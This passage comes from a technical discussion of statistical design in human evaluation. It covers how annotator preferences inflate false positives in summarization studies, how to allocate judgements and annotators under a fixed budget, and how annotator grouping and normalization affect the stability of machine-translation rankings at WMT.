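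This does not show that the eight systems were equally good. With only three annotators, the ratio would have had to exceed about 2.8 to be significant. For that, the best and worst systems would have had to be roughly 0.74 points apart, and they were 0.34 points apart.

Studies of the annotators themselves can have a similar problem. Pei and Jurgens built the POPQUORN dataset to examine how people's backgrounds affect their labels. Their model allowed for differences between items but not between individual annotators. When *Who and What?* (2026) repeated the analysis with a random intercept for each annotator, all the significant effects disappeared. Each annotator belongs to only one age group, for example, so individual severity does not cancel as it does when one person rates two systems, and a few harsh annotators in one group can look like a group difference.

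*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found the same bias in simulations that resampled datasets containing annotator IDs. Ignoring that annotators judge many items made p-values substantially too small.

### Remedies and their limits

Steen and Markert suggest avoiding these false positives either by using a mixed-effects model like theirs or by averaging the data into independent pieces before running a simple test.

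A mixed-effects model keeps false positives low only if it includes random slopes. Barr and colleagues tested this with simulated psychology experiments in which 24 participants responded under two conditions. In the version most like a comparison of systems, a model with only random intercepts had a false positive rate of 44% with 12 items and 50% with 24 items. Adding random slopes for both participants and items lowered the rate to about 6%.

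Random intercepts alone produce so many false positives because they account for severity, which already cancels when each annotator judges both systems. Removing severity from the residual makes the remaining noise look smaller, so the test is more likely to find a significant difference, even though the model does not account for annotators' differing preferences between the systems. The description "a mixed-effects model with random effects for annotators" therefore doesn't show whether the model accounts for those preferences. In an informal survey of one psychology journal, Barr and colleagues found 20 articles that used such models. Six didn't specify which random effects they included, and another six used only intercepts.

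Barr and colleagues recommend what they call the maximal model, which includes every random effect the design allows. In a study that compares systems, this means a random slope whenever the same annotator judges each system more than once. But the model can become too complicated for the data. With five sets of summaries, each annotator has an intercept and four slopes, so the model has to estimate 15 variances and covariances for annotators and another 15 for documents. The fitting software sometimes fails to find a solution.

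Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, object that the maximal model can considerably reduce power. They would keep only the random effects that the data support. This is reasonable with plenty of annotators but risky with three. As Barr and colleagues point out, a small sample may fail to show variation that exists, and the analyst will then drop the term that protects against false positives.

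No choice of model fully solves the problem of having only three annotators. The 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three people runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With 60 people, it runs from 0.85 to 1.22 times the estimate. Three people may also agree by chance. With the variances in the worked example, about 15% of three-annotator studies would show no more disagreement about the systems than random error alone would produce. The estimated annotator variance would then be zero, and the analysis would be as overconfident as one that ignored annotators.

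The test also has to allow for this uncertainty. If nearly all the noise comes from three annotators, a difference should be 4.3 standard errors from zero before it counts as significant at the 5% level. Many mixed-effects analyses use the large-sample cutoff of 1.96, which here would give false positives about 19% of the time even if the model were correct.

Averaging is simpler. No two blocks in the 60-annotator study share annotators or documents, so the researcher can average each system's scores within a block and then run an ordinary test on the 20 block averages. Anyone can check this calculation, and it requires no assumptions about how annotators' tastes are distributed.

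But the study needs enough separate blocks, so the researcher has to plan for them before collecting data. The irregular allocations common on crowdsourcing platforms usually don't divide into blocks. If three people judge everything, there is only one block, and no test is possible because a single average has no scatter.

Few summarization researchers seem to have adopted either remedy. Steen's later thesis, *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, covers the human evaluations in summarization papers from two 2024 conferences. It found only 11, eight of which used five annotators or fewer. One study reported a statistical test, which did not account for annotators. The other ten reported no test, so they cannot contain a false positive in the technical sense, but a reader who compares their averages by eye has even less protection against being misled by a few people's tastes.

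### From words to annotators

Psychologists had this argument about words decades earlier. In 1973 Herbert Clark published *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a critique of how researchers analysed experiments on language. Barr and colleagues explain that the usual analysis treated the participants as a sample of people but ignored that the words were also a sample. Suppose that participants recognize 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. The experimenter may have picked unusually easy nouns. If so, testing more people on the same words would only make the mistaken conclusion that people recognize nouns faster look more certain.

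Clark proposed a statistic, min-F′, that allows for variation among people and words at the same time. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments to see how much it mattered to allow for both. In extreme cases in their simulations, tests that allowed for only one had a false positive rate at least ten times too high. Min-F′ was also too strict when people or words varied little.

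Many psychologists thought min-F′ was too strict. For a time, the *Journal of Memory and Language* expected authors to report it, but never required it to be significant. Researchers came to usually run one test across participants and another across items, and to accept a result if both were significant. Mixed-effects models later let them account for participants and items in a single analysis.

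Summarization researchers made the reverse of the mistake Clark described. A t-test across documents treats the documents as a sample but the annotators as the only readers that exist. In either case, if differences among people or words contribute to the noise, an analysis that leaves them out will understate the uncertainty in its results.

### When annotators can count as fixed

The 40% are errors if the researcher is making a claim about readers in general. In each simulated study, the three annotators may well have preferred one system, even though readers in general did not. If the claim is only about those three people, as with the publisher's three editors, a t-test on the document averages is sound. Statisticians call this treating the annotators as fixed.

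Even for this narrower claim, the analyst should not test all 300 judgements as if they were independent. The three judgements of each document are still related, because some documents suit one system better whoever is judging. With the variances in the worked example, treating them as independent would give a false positive rate of about 9%.

The narrower claim that "our annotators preferred X" may also be less informative than it sounds, because it suggests that they agreed, while the test concerns only their average. In the emoji study, all three annotators favoured the same system in only 5 of the 28 pairs. In most of the comparisons that were significant when annotators were treated as fixed, at least one annotator favoured the other system.

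The lack of a random sample doesn't justify leaving differences among annotators out of the analysis. Researchers sometimes give this reason for treating annotators as fixed. The annotators may have been colleagues, or whoever was online that afternoon. That is a good reason not to make claims about all readers. But if a study with three colleagues would give a different answer with three others from the same department, its result is uncertain even for that department.

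Training is a better defence. If annotators follow detailed guidelines that leave little room for taste, they may hardly differ in which system they prefer. The annotator term is then close to zero, and it makes little difference whether the analyst treats annotators as fixed or random. But the researcher has to show this, and three people's ratings are weak evidence. Data from a larger group trained on the same guidelines would be much more convincing.

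## One judgement per summary or three: spending a fixed budget when comparing systems

An analysis that allows for annotators' preferences has a larger standard error than one that ignores them. A researcher who switches to it will report fewer false differences but also miss more real ones. A better design can recover some of that lost power at no extra cost. With a budget of 300 judgements per system, for example, the researcher can assign three annotators to each summary and cover 100 documents, or assign one to each summary and cover 300.

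Summarization studies almost always collect several judgements per summary. Of the 67 studies in Steen and Markert's survey that reported the number, 62 collected more than one. In the 2019 conference papers that Card and colleagues examined, 57% of experiments used three.

Steen and Markert trace the habit to corpus annotation, citing a 1996 article by Jean Carletta on measuring agreement. Other people will train and test systems on a corpus, so each label should be right, and a second or third judgement helps to ensure that. But when comparing systems, only the average scores matter, and judging a new summary may make those more accurate than judging an old one again.

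Researchers sometimes also merge the judgements of each item, as corpus builders do. Chen and colleagues, for example, took a majority vote of three annotators on each pair of interfaces. Suppose that judgements are independent and 56% of them favour system X on every item. The majority of three will favour X about 59% of the time, so its lead over an even split grows by half, from 6 points to 9. But the researcher now has 100 votes instead of 300 judgements, which makes the standard error 1.7 times as large. Overall, voting loses as much information as discarding about a quarter of the judgements.

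### More documents for the same number of judgements

The worked example from earlier sections had variances of 0.05 for system-by-annotator, 0.25 for system-by-document and 1 for the residual. Suppose 60 annotators judge five documents each, which gives 300 judgements of each system. The researcher can put the annotators into groups of three who judge the same five documents, or give every annotator five documents of their own.

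| Design | Documents | Judgements per summary | Annotator term | Document term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed within blocks | 100 | 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.115 |
| Nested | 300 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0033 | 0.100 |

The annotators do the same amount of work in both designs, so the annotator and residual terms are the same. Only the document term changes, because the nested study covers three times as many documents. If the true gap between two systems is 0.3 points, the nested design raises power from 74% to 85%. To get the same precision with three judgements per summary, the researcher would need 80 annotators instead of 60.

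Judd and colleagues show that this holds generally. Any crossed design becomes more powerful if each participant gets the same number of targets as before, but different ones from everybody else's, provided that the effect varies from target to target. If no summarizer did relatively better on some documents than on others, the document term would be zero and the two designs would be equally precise. If the system-by-document variance were 1 instead of 0.25, the standard errors would differ much more, at 0.168 and 0.122.

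Steen and Markert tested the prediction on their own data. They drew many smaller studies, some nested and some crossed, from the judgements of their 60 annotators, and correlated each one's system scores with those of the full study. For the same annotation effort, the nested studies matched the full study at least as well as the crossed ones, and usually better. This was true for both ratings and rankings, and for both coherence and repetition.

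They also simulated new ratings from their fitted models, with five documents per annotator and between 3 and 60 annotators. The nested design had more power throughout, and its advantage was greatest with few judgements. They acknowledge that their power figures are probably too high, because they treated the observed differences between systems as the true ones. This affects both designs, so the comparison between them is still useful.

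The simulation may even have understated the advantage. For nested studies, Steen and Markert dropped all document effects from the regression because no two annotators shared a document. But the same annotator still judges several summaries of each document, and an easy document can raise the scores of all those summaries. Judd and colleagues' model for this design keeps an intercept for each document, without which that shared variation counts as noise.

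A nested study is also easy to analyse. The researcher averages the difference between X and Y over each annotator's five documents and runs a paired t-test on the 60 averages, which are independent because no two annotators share a document. The crossed study has only 20 independent blocks to test.

### Why the annotator count comes first

Changing from three judgements per summary to one helps little when a study has very few annotators. The next table holds the variances and the 300 judgements per system fixed and varies only the number of annotators.

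| Annotators | Standard error, 100 documents × 3 | Standard error, 300 documents × 1 | Annotator term's share of the nested variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.212 | 0.204 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.168 | 0.158 | 67% |
| 12 | 0.141 | 0.129 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.122 | 0.108 | 29% |
| 60 | 0.115 | 0.100 | 17% |
| 300 | 0.110 | 0.093 | 4% |

With three annotators, tripling the number of documents reduces the standard error by only 4%, while spreading the original work over 12 people reduces it by a third. Beyond about 30 annotators, covering more documents helps more than recruiting more people. Judd and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb, which is to add to the smaller sample when the two variances are about equal.

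In Steen and Markert's simulations, power also fell sharply when only a few annotators took part. They kept 100 documents and three judgements per summary and varied the number of annotators from 3 to 75. The drop was larger for the simple test on block averages than for the mixed-effects model, since fewer annotators also mean fewer blocks.

More judgements from the same few people cannot make up for this. Judd and colleagues point out that if one sample stays small, power levels off below 100% no matter how large the other gets. In the example, a study with three annotators has at most a 38% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3, even with unlimited documents. If the test has to use those same three people to estimate how much annotators vary, the maximum is about 17%.

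Low power also distorts the differences that a study finds. In the crossed study with three annotators, an observed gap has to reach 0.42 points to be significant. If the true gap is 0.3, any significant result overstates it by nearly 40% or more. Card and colleagues warn that published improvements from small studies are likely to be exaggerated for this reason.

They seem to contradict Steen and Markert by advising more annotators per item. In their simulations of a setting where annotators varied little, detecting a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 took ten or more judgements per item with 100 items. But every annotator judged every item in those simulations, so going from three judgements per item to ten also meant going from 3 annotators to 10, and from 300 judgements in total to 1,000.

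In the worked example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.130 when 10 annotators all judge the same 100 documents, and 0.135 when each judges 30 documents of their own. The second design uses 300 judgements of each system rather than 1,000. Nearly all the benefit comes from having ten annotators, rather than from having them all judge the same summaries.

Language models used as judges have lasting preferences too, and the same formula applies to them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected about 350,000 scores from nine model judges. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of prompts for testing chatbots, one judge needed 153 items to be as reliable as two judges with 30 items. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, which made the disagreement larger than it would be among good current models. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, their disagreement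 about systems was tiny compared with the real differences between the systems, and one judge was enough. This may not hold for human annotators, since someone who likes short summaries can still pick the shorter of two.

### How many judgements altogether

The number of judgements a study needs depends mostly on how small a difference it has to detect. Halving the difference quadruples the number. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a calculation by Wei and Jia that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale in a machine translation contest takes 10,000 judgements, even from perfect annotators.

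For studies in which people choose between two outputs, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula. If a share p of judgements favours the better system and ties don't count, the study needs about

n = 2.63 / (p − 0.5)²

judgements for 90% power at the 5% level. A system that wins 56% of the time needs 731, and one that wins 53% needs about 2,900. Lee applied this to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts. Most of the well-sampled pairs of models were far enough apart that a few dozen judgements would do. But 6 of the 34 pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and a typical one of those needed about 500.

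The formula assumes independent judgements. Lee tested this by allowing judgements of the same prompt to be related, and found almost no effect, which is unsurprising because visitors rarely reuse a prompt. The test didn't cover several judgements by the same person, which is the more serious problem in a study with a few hired annotators.

Lee also gives a correction for related judgements, which treats them all as one group. It is easy to adapt to A annotators who share the work equally. If ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same annotator, the 731 becomes

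n = 731 × (1 − ρ) / (1 − 731ρ / A)

Suppose that X wins 56% of the time on average, but annotators' personal rates vary around that with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. This modest variation corresponds to a ρ of about 0.01.

| Annotators | Judgements needed | Judgements per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough | – |
| 8 | 8,400 | 1,050 |
| 12 | 1,850 | 154 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 57 |
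| 60 | 820 | 14 |
| 731 | 731 | 1 |

So a sample-size formula for judgements is only safe if the researcher has first settled on a reasonable number of annotators.

The formula also requires a value for p before the study begins. Lee recommends a pilot study of 30 to 100 judgements, and gives an example in which 50 judgements produce a win rate of 56%. But that estimate has a standard error of 7 points. The true rate could be 50%, in which case there is no difference to find, or 70%, in which case 66 judgements would be enough. It is safer to decide what difference would be worth knowing about and plan for that.

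Card and colleagues suggest calculating power for a range of plausible differences. They do this by simulating the planned study thousands of times, running the intended test on each artificial dataset, and counting how often it finds the difference. For ratings, the simulation needs seven numbers: the baseline score, the gap between systems, and five variances. With a small pool of annotators, the most important of these is how much annotators differ in which system they prefer, which is also the hardest to estimate from a pilot with three people. A pilot with 20 people judging three documents each would give a much better estimate from the same 60 judgements.

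Few papers report statistical power, but *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of legal text with five evaluators, does. It used Card and colleagues' script to estimate a 33% chance of distinguishing its two best automatic metrics.

### Two studies that recommend small samples

Some researchers have estimated how many items an evaluation needs by checking how much of a finished one they could have skipped, and their estimates are low. In *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2024) had three evaluators rate 273 computer-generated weather descriptions. They removed 27 on which all three disagreed, drew thousands of random samples from the remaining 246, and tested whether the scores in each sample were distributed differently from those in the full set. With 24 texts, they found a difference in fewer than 10% of samples, both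 for each real evaluator and for five artificial ones with different scoring habits. They concluded that 24 texts would have been enough.

This conclusion depends heavily on the test. Every sample came from the set it was compared with, so there was never a real difference to find. A test at the 0.1 level, the level they used, should therefore report a difference about 10% of the time, even for very small samples. Passing that threshold is little evidence of precision. About half of the 246 texts had a positive overall rating, and an estimate of that share from 24 texts has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The required number of texts rose to as many as 90 with a threshold of 5%, and to 245, almost the whole set, with a threshold of 1%.

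The study also had only one system, so it cannot show how many items a comparison needs. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) collected rankings of three models' summaries for 100 articles from each of three news datasets, then repeatedly drew random sets of 50 articles. The model that won over the full 100 articles also won in every set of 50, and they concluded that 50 articles are enough to establish which of two models people prefer.

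"People" here means three annotators for two of the datasets and one for the third, and the same annotators' preferences affect every random set. The full set of 100 articles is also not a reliable standard for judging the random sets. On one dataset, StableLM beat FlanT5 by 54% to 46%, which would be only 1.4 standard errors from a tie even if all 300 judgements were independent. Fifty articles may well be enough when two models are far apart, but resampling articles cannot show whether a different group of annotators would agree.

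Another way to economize is to use automatic scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) examines how far they can reduce the number of human labels, either by guiding the choice of items or by supplementing the labels. It measures success against the average of all the human labels in the same dataset. Such methods can reduce the error from covering too few items, but if the labels come from three people, the methods still estimate only what those three people prefer.

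### When annotators or documents are expensive

If statistical power were the only concern, each annotator would judge a single document. Steen and Markert call this unrealistic because each new annotator costs money to recruit and instruct. The best number of documents per annotator depends on how large that fixed cost is.

Suppose recruiting and training one annotator costs as much as having them judge nine documents, and the budget would pay for judging 840 documents if training were free. The table shows what nested studies could achieve on that budget, with the same variances as before.

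| Annotators | Documents each | Total documents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1 | 84 | 0.176 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 0.100 |
| 35 | 15 | 525 | 0.087 |
| 14 | 51 | 714 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 271 | 813 | 0.191 |

Hiring 84 people to judge one document each spends most of the money on training, and is almost as bad as hiring three people to judge everything. The best workload is about 15 documents per person. If the fixed cost per person equals the cost of judging F documents, the best workload is √(F × (system-by-document variance + residual variance) / system-by-annotator variance), which is 5√F with these variances. Training that costs four times as much would only double the best workload. The standard error changes slowly near the best workload, so a rough estimate of the fixed cost is good enough.

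Documents can be the scarce resource instead. Judd and colleagues describe a study in which 30 participants each give 15 responses. A fully crossed version needs 15 targets (here, documents), while a nested one needs 450, and that many may be impossible to find. They suggest splitting the participants into three groups of ten, each with its own 15 targets, which requires 45 in total. With the variances above, the standard error would be 0.203 for the crossed study, 0.137 for the three groups and 0.094 for the nested study. Adding 30 documents to the crossed study's 15 would therefore achieve more than half of the reduction in standard error that adding 435 would.

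Several judgements per item may be the right choice if each document costs money to prepare, for example because a physician has to write a reference answer. In the worked example, with plenty of annotators, one judgement per item is best if preparing a document costs less than half as much as having one person judge it. Three are best if preparation costs between one and a half and three times as much as a judgement. Preparation costs could therefore justify collecting several judgements per item in medicine or law, but not in news summarization, where the articles cost almost nothing.

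*Beyond Factual QA* (2026) shows both kinds of scarcity. Twelve annotators, three for each of four languages, rated 240 answers from four models, with three ratings per answer. According to the paper, a larger study was not feasible because the task needed native speakers who knew the subject. But the same 720 ratings could have covered 720 answers with one rating each. If all the models answered the same questions, this would reduce the standard error of a comparison across all four languages from 0.167 to 0.149, using the variances in the example. The real gain might be smaller because the questions came from only 20 videos, and answers about the same video probably have a lot in common.

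### A small overlap

A purely nested study gives no measure of inter-annotator agreement. Reviewers may ask for this measure, and it can reveal instructions that annotators understand differently. If one annotator's scores look suspicious, the researcher also cannot compare them with anyone else's for the same summaries.

A small set of shared documents provides most of this information. Suppose each of the 60 annotators still judges five documents, but shares one of them with two other annotators and judges the other four alone. The study then covers 260 documents, of which 20 have three judgements per summary and 240 have one. The standard error is 0.103, compared with 0.100 for the purely nested study and 0.115 when every summary has three judgements. Power for a gap of 0.3 is about 83%. Since groups of three annotators now share a document, the researcher should average within each group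 before running a simple test, or use a mixed-effects model.

If the study compares five systems, the shared documents provide 100 summaries with three ratings each. For a Krippendorff's alpha of around 0.2, the standard error would be roughly 0.07. That is precise enough to distinguish poor from moderate agreement, but not an alpha of 0.2 from one of 0.3.

The overlap also helps in planning the next study. With one judgement per summary, a researcher cannot tell whether an odd score reflects an unusual document or a careless rating, but with repeat judgements the two can be separated. If most of the noise comes from the ratings and very little from the documents, extra documents help less than the example suggests, and the researcher loses little by collecting repeat judgements.

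Disagreeing with two colleagues on one shared document is weak evidence against an annotator, who might have good reasons. A stronger check is to have all 60 people judge the same document as one of their five, and to include a deliberately scrambled summary. Anyone who gives that summary top marks probably wasn't reading. The researcher should leave this document out of the comparison between systems, because otherwise a single article would supply a fifth of the data. Leaving it out raises the standard error to 0.110, which is still lower than in the fully repeated design.

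A careless annotator also does less harm in a large pool. Someone who clicks at random favours no system on average, so their judgements shrink the measured gap between systems. One such annotator among 60 reduces it by less than 2%, while one among three reduces it by a third.

The shared summaries can also help to decide whether a language model could replace some of the annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a procedure for deciding this, uses three human judgements per item and recommends at least 100 items. The 100 shared summaries would just meet that minimum, but they would come from only 20 documents and so carry less information than 100 unrelated summaries.

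## Machine translation: stable system rankings from a small pool of professional annotators

The best designs in the summarization example used 35 to 60 annotators. Researchers who evaluate machine translation often can't hire that many, because the work needs professional translators with practice in marking errors. For one language pair, they may have only six or seven. Since the number of annotators is nearly fixed, researchers mainly have to decide who judges which translations.

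### From marked errors to a score

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator compares a translation with its source text and marks every error. The translator gives each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity, major or minor. A formula then calculates the score by adding up penalties for the errors, so lower is better. In the usual weighting, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1.

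A system might translate the German sentence "Der Zug fährt am Donnerstag um halb acht ab" ("The train leaves at half past seven on Thursday") as "The train drives off on Thursday at half past eight", without a full stop.

| Error | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "half past eight" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "drives off" | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |
| Missing full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

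The sentence scores 6.1. A stricter translator might call "drives off" a major error, which would raise the score to 10.1. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found that professionals often differed in this way without anyone doing the task wrong. In their English–German data, two systems with neighbouring ranks averaged 1.05 and 1.09 points per segment. Over 1,315 segments, that gap is about 53 points, which is roughly the difference made by rating 13 errors as major instead of minor.

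### The ratings and how often a ranking repeats

Riley and colleagues at Google collected nearly 140,000 MQM ratings of translations from WMT22, the 2022 edition of a yearly translation contest. Three annotators judged every system's translation of each document.

| | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 181 | 181 |
| Segments (usually one sentence) | 1,315 | 2,037 |
| Systems, including one human translation | 15 | 13 |
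| Annotators | 7 | 6 |
| Segment ratings per annotator, on average | 8,450 | 13,240 |

The Chinese data form a block design with two blocks of about 90 documents, each judged by a separate group of three translators. The German data have seven blocks of about 26 documents, judged by overlapping groups of three. Translators A, B and C judged one block, B, C and D judged the next, and so on.

The researchers wanted to know which designs give a stable ranking, meaning one that a repeat of the study would reproduce. They simulated the repeats. For each design, a computer drew ratings from the dataset as if only some of them existed, ranked the systems, and did this 250 times in most of the comparisons. To compare two of these simulated studies, it listed every difference between systems that was statistically significant in the first study and checked whether the second put all those pairs in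 the same order, significantly or not. The stable ranking probability is

ordered pairs of studies in which every such difference recurs / all ordered pairs of studies

The pairs are ordered because each study in a pair serves once as the original and once as the repeat. Suppose the original finds system A significantly better than B and C, but finds no significant difference between B and C. A repeat that ranks them A, C, B counts as a success because only A's lead over the other two has to hold. Ranking them C, A, B counts as a failure because C is now above A, even though A still beats B.

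This is a strict measure. If a study finds 60 significant differences, and each has an independent 99% chance of recurring, all 60 recur only 55% of the time. Riley and colleagues preferred this measure to an average correlation because many systems were so far apart that almost any design ranked them correctly, so correlations differed little between designs.

A study with no significant differences cannot fail this stability test, so a design could seem stable merely because it has low power. This weakness probably didn't affect the conclusions, since about a dozen other measures, including ordinary correlations, supported them.

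The significance test is a randomization test that swaps two systems' scores a whole document at a time. As in the summarization studies, some of the significant differences will therefore reflect an annotator's taste. These differences are the most likely to disappear when other people in the pool do more of the judging.

### One annotator for all translations of a document

Rankings were much more stable when the same annotator judged every system's translation of a document. Riley and colleagues call this pseudo-side-by-side, because the annotator still sees one translation at a time. For English–German, it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations without such a rule.

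Without such a rule, differences in severity no longer cancel out. Suppose a lenient translator averages 1 point per segment and a strict one averages 3, and they randomly split the translations of 100 documents by systems X and Y. The strict one could easily get 55 of X's translations and 45 of Y's. If the systems are equally good, X will average 2.1 and Y 1.9. In the German data, a gap of 0.2 separated second place from seventh.

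The researchers also tried giving each annotator equally many translations from every system, but not necessarily of the same documents. This cancels out differences in annotators' severity and produced a large improvement, though generally a smaller one than pseudo-side-by-side. It doesn't cancel out an annotator's reactions to particular texts. For example, a translator who is strict about legal wording will distort the comparison if they judge system X's translation of a contract and a colleague judges system Y's, whereas if one person judges both, the same strictness applies to both.

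Neither arrangement removes a lasting preference for one system's style, which only more annotators can average out.

### Uneven workloads

If nothing limits how much each person does, a few fast annotators can dominate the ranking. A cap on each person's share prevents this but slows the study, because the fast annotators have to stop early.

Riley and colleagues measured how evenly annotators shared the work with normalized entropy, which is 1 when everyone does the same amount and 0 when one person does everything. The most uneven German studies that their data allowed had an entropy of 0.51, which corresponds to three annotators who do 43%, 43% and 14% of the work. In the annotator term of the formula, this counts as 2.6 annotators with equal workloads instead of seven. The most uneven Chinese studies had an entropy of 0.38, which corresponds to two annotators who each do half the work.

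Balanced studies were more stable in the German data, as expected, but very uneven studies were more stable in the Chinese data. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to how the Chinese annotators agreed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Single documents | 0.40 | 0.29 |
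| All documents that both annotators judged | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Two Chinese annotators often disagreed about a document but ranked the systems similarly over a whole block, so it made little difference which of them judged the block. Dividing it among three people added noise that depended on who judged which document.

This is weak evidence for uneven workloads. Pairs of Chinese annotators had about 90 documents in common and pairs of German ones at most about 52, so the Chinese totals had more chance to converge. The simulation may also have raised the measured stability. With one person per block, only nine combinations of annotators are possible, so about one repeat in nine would reuse almost exactly the same ratings and be stable automatically. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise.

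### Adjusting for strict annotators afterwards

If the allocation was poor, researchers can adjust the scores afterwards. Z-score normalization subtracts an annotator's average from each of their scores and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose a strict translator's scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 4, and a lenient translator's scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. A 7 from the strict translator and a 3 from the lenient one both become 1.

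In a pseudo-side-by-side study, the subtraction changes nothing, because it affects all systems equally. The division can still help, because strict annotators tend to have more widely spread scores, and without it their opinions about the systems count for more.

In the balanced, grouped studies that Riley and colleagues recommend, z-score normalization improved stability modestly for Chinese and very slightly for German when there were many documents. The gains were much larger in studies with uneven workloads or no grouping. Normalization could make ungrouped studies as stable as grouped ones for Chinese, but it did not make uneven studies as stable as balanced ones for German.

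The researchers tested two other adjustments. The first scaled every annotator's scores to the same average, which helped ungrouped studies slightly less than z-scores did. The second also gave more weight to annotators who marked more errors, on the theory that experts overlook errors more often than they invent them, but it brought little benefit.

Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores help most in studies that don't follow their other advice. Z-scores can also do harm in an ungrouped study. If an annotator happened to judge mostly the better systems, subtracting that annotator's average score removes part of those systems' real lead.

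### One rating on more documents

With the same total number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The simulated studies in this comparison used fresh samples of documents because only three ratings of each translation existed, so double-rated studies that reused the same documents would have shared more ratings with each other by chance.

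This agrees with Steen and Markert's result for summaries, because in both cases only new documents average out the variation between documents. But Steen and Markert could also vary the number of annotators, up to 60. The translation studies always drew on the same six or seven people, so they cannot show whether six or seven are enough.

Riley and colleagues do not recommend a specific number of documents, because the right balance between cost and reliability depends on the study. The formula shows how much extra documents can help when the pool of annotators is fixed. The table assumes seven annotators with equal workloads and uses the variances invented for the summarization example.

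| Documents | Ratings per translation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 0.205 |
| 90 | 2 | 0.176 |
| 180 | 1 | 0.168 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.130 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.120 |

At 180 documents, the annotator term already accounts for half of the variance.

Scoring single segments takes far more ratings. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, which concluded that each segment needs at least 15 ratings from crowd workers.

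### Annotators at WMT in 2025 and 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) organizes the contest that supplied these translations. Its 2025 human evaluation covered 16 language pairs, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe the annotators in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Microsoft supplied professional translators and linguists for Chinese and Japanese. Charles University in Prague used linguists, researchers and students for the pairs involving Czech, and the crowdsourcing company Toloka used high-performing members of its paid crowd for six languages. The paper's abstract loosely calls all of them professional annotators.

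Two language pairs used MQM with one judgement per translation. The other 14 used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark major and minor errors without categories and then give a score from 0 to 100. The organizers divided the work into tasks that took one person about an hour and included translations from several systems. Each translated segment received two judgements. Every annotator also completed the same control task, so it is possible to compare how strictly they judge and calculate their agreement.

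| Language pair | Annotators | Judgements | Judgements per annotator | Agreement (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→Japanese | 40 | 7,182 | 180 | 0.28 |
| English→Chinese | 39 | 7,524 | 193 | 0.23 |
| English→Italian | 7 | 7,740 | 1,106 | 0.51 |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 7,562 | 2,521 | 0.96 |
| English→Ukrainian | 2 | 7,562 | 3,781 | 0.64 |
| English→Czech | 1 | 6,518 | 6,518 | – |

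Judgements per item are the same in every row, while the annotator count ranges from 1 to 40.

Even a published count can be unclear. The count for Czech is a single annotator, which is hard to reconcile with two judgements per segment and a team of linguists and students. Perhaps one person judged everything twice, or several people shared an account. The counts for the 14 ESA pairs add up to 131, but *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) reports 158 users in the 2025 evaluation. Annotators for the two MQM pairs may account for some of the difference.

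The hour-long tasks also made it hard to follow Riley and colleagues' advice on grouping. English news documents averaged almost seven segments, so at 90 seconds per segment, judging 18 systems' translations of one document would take three hours. With 40 annotators, it is unlikely that one person did all the tasks for a document unless the organizers arranged it. The official scores are plain averages, uncorrected for annotator severity, so any imbalance remains in them.

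The organizers tested differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems' scores segment by segment and does not treat annotators as a sample. On this test, GPT-4.1 (77.0 points) was significantly better than CommandA (74.0) at translating into Egyptian Arabic, but three people made all the judgements.

WMT (2026) announced contrastive evaluation for 2026, in which annotators see several systems' translations of a document together. Partners for reference translations and human evaluation again included companies such as Microsoft and Toloka, as well as universities and language institutes. According to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the organizers presented the results in Budapest under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

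Showing translations together makes grouping faster, because the annotator reads the source once for several systems. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this on English–Japanese translations from nine systems and a human. Showing three at once cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17.

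The effect on the ranking was small. Rankings from part of the data had an average tau of 0.81 with the full ranking, compared with 0.80 when annotators saw one translation at a time and 0.79 when they saw two. A stronger system on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, but choosing the systems for each screen at random should largely even this out. The paper does not state the number of annotators, but it lists six answers to a question in the exit questionnaire, which suggests there were about six.

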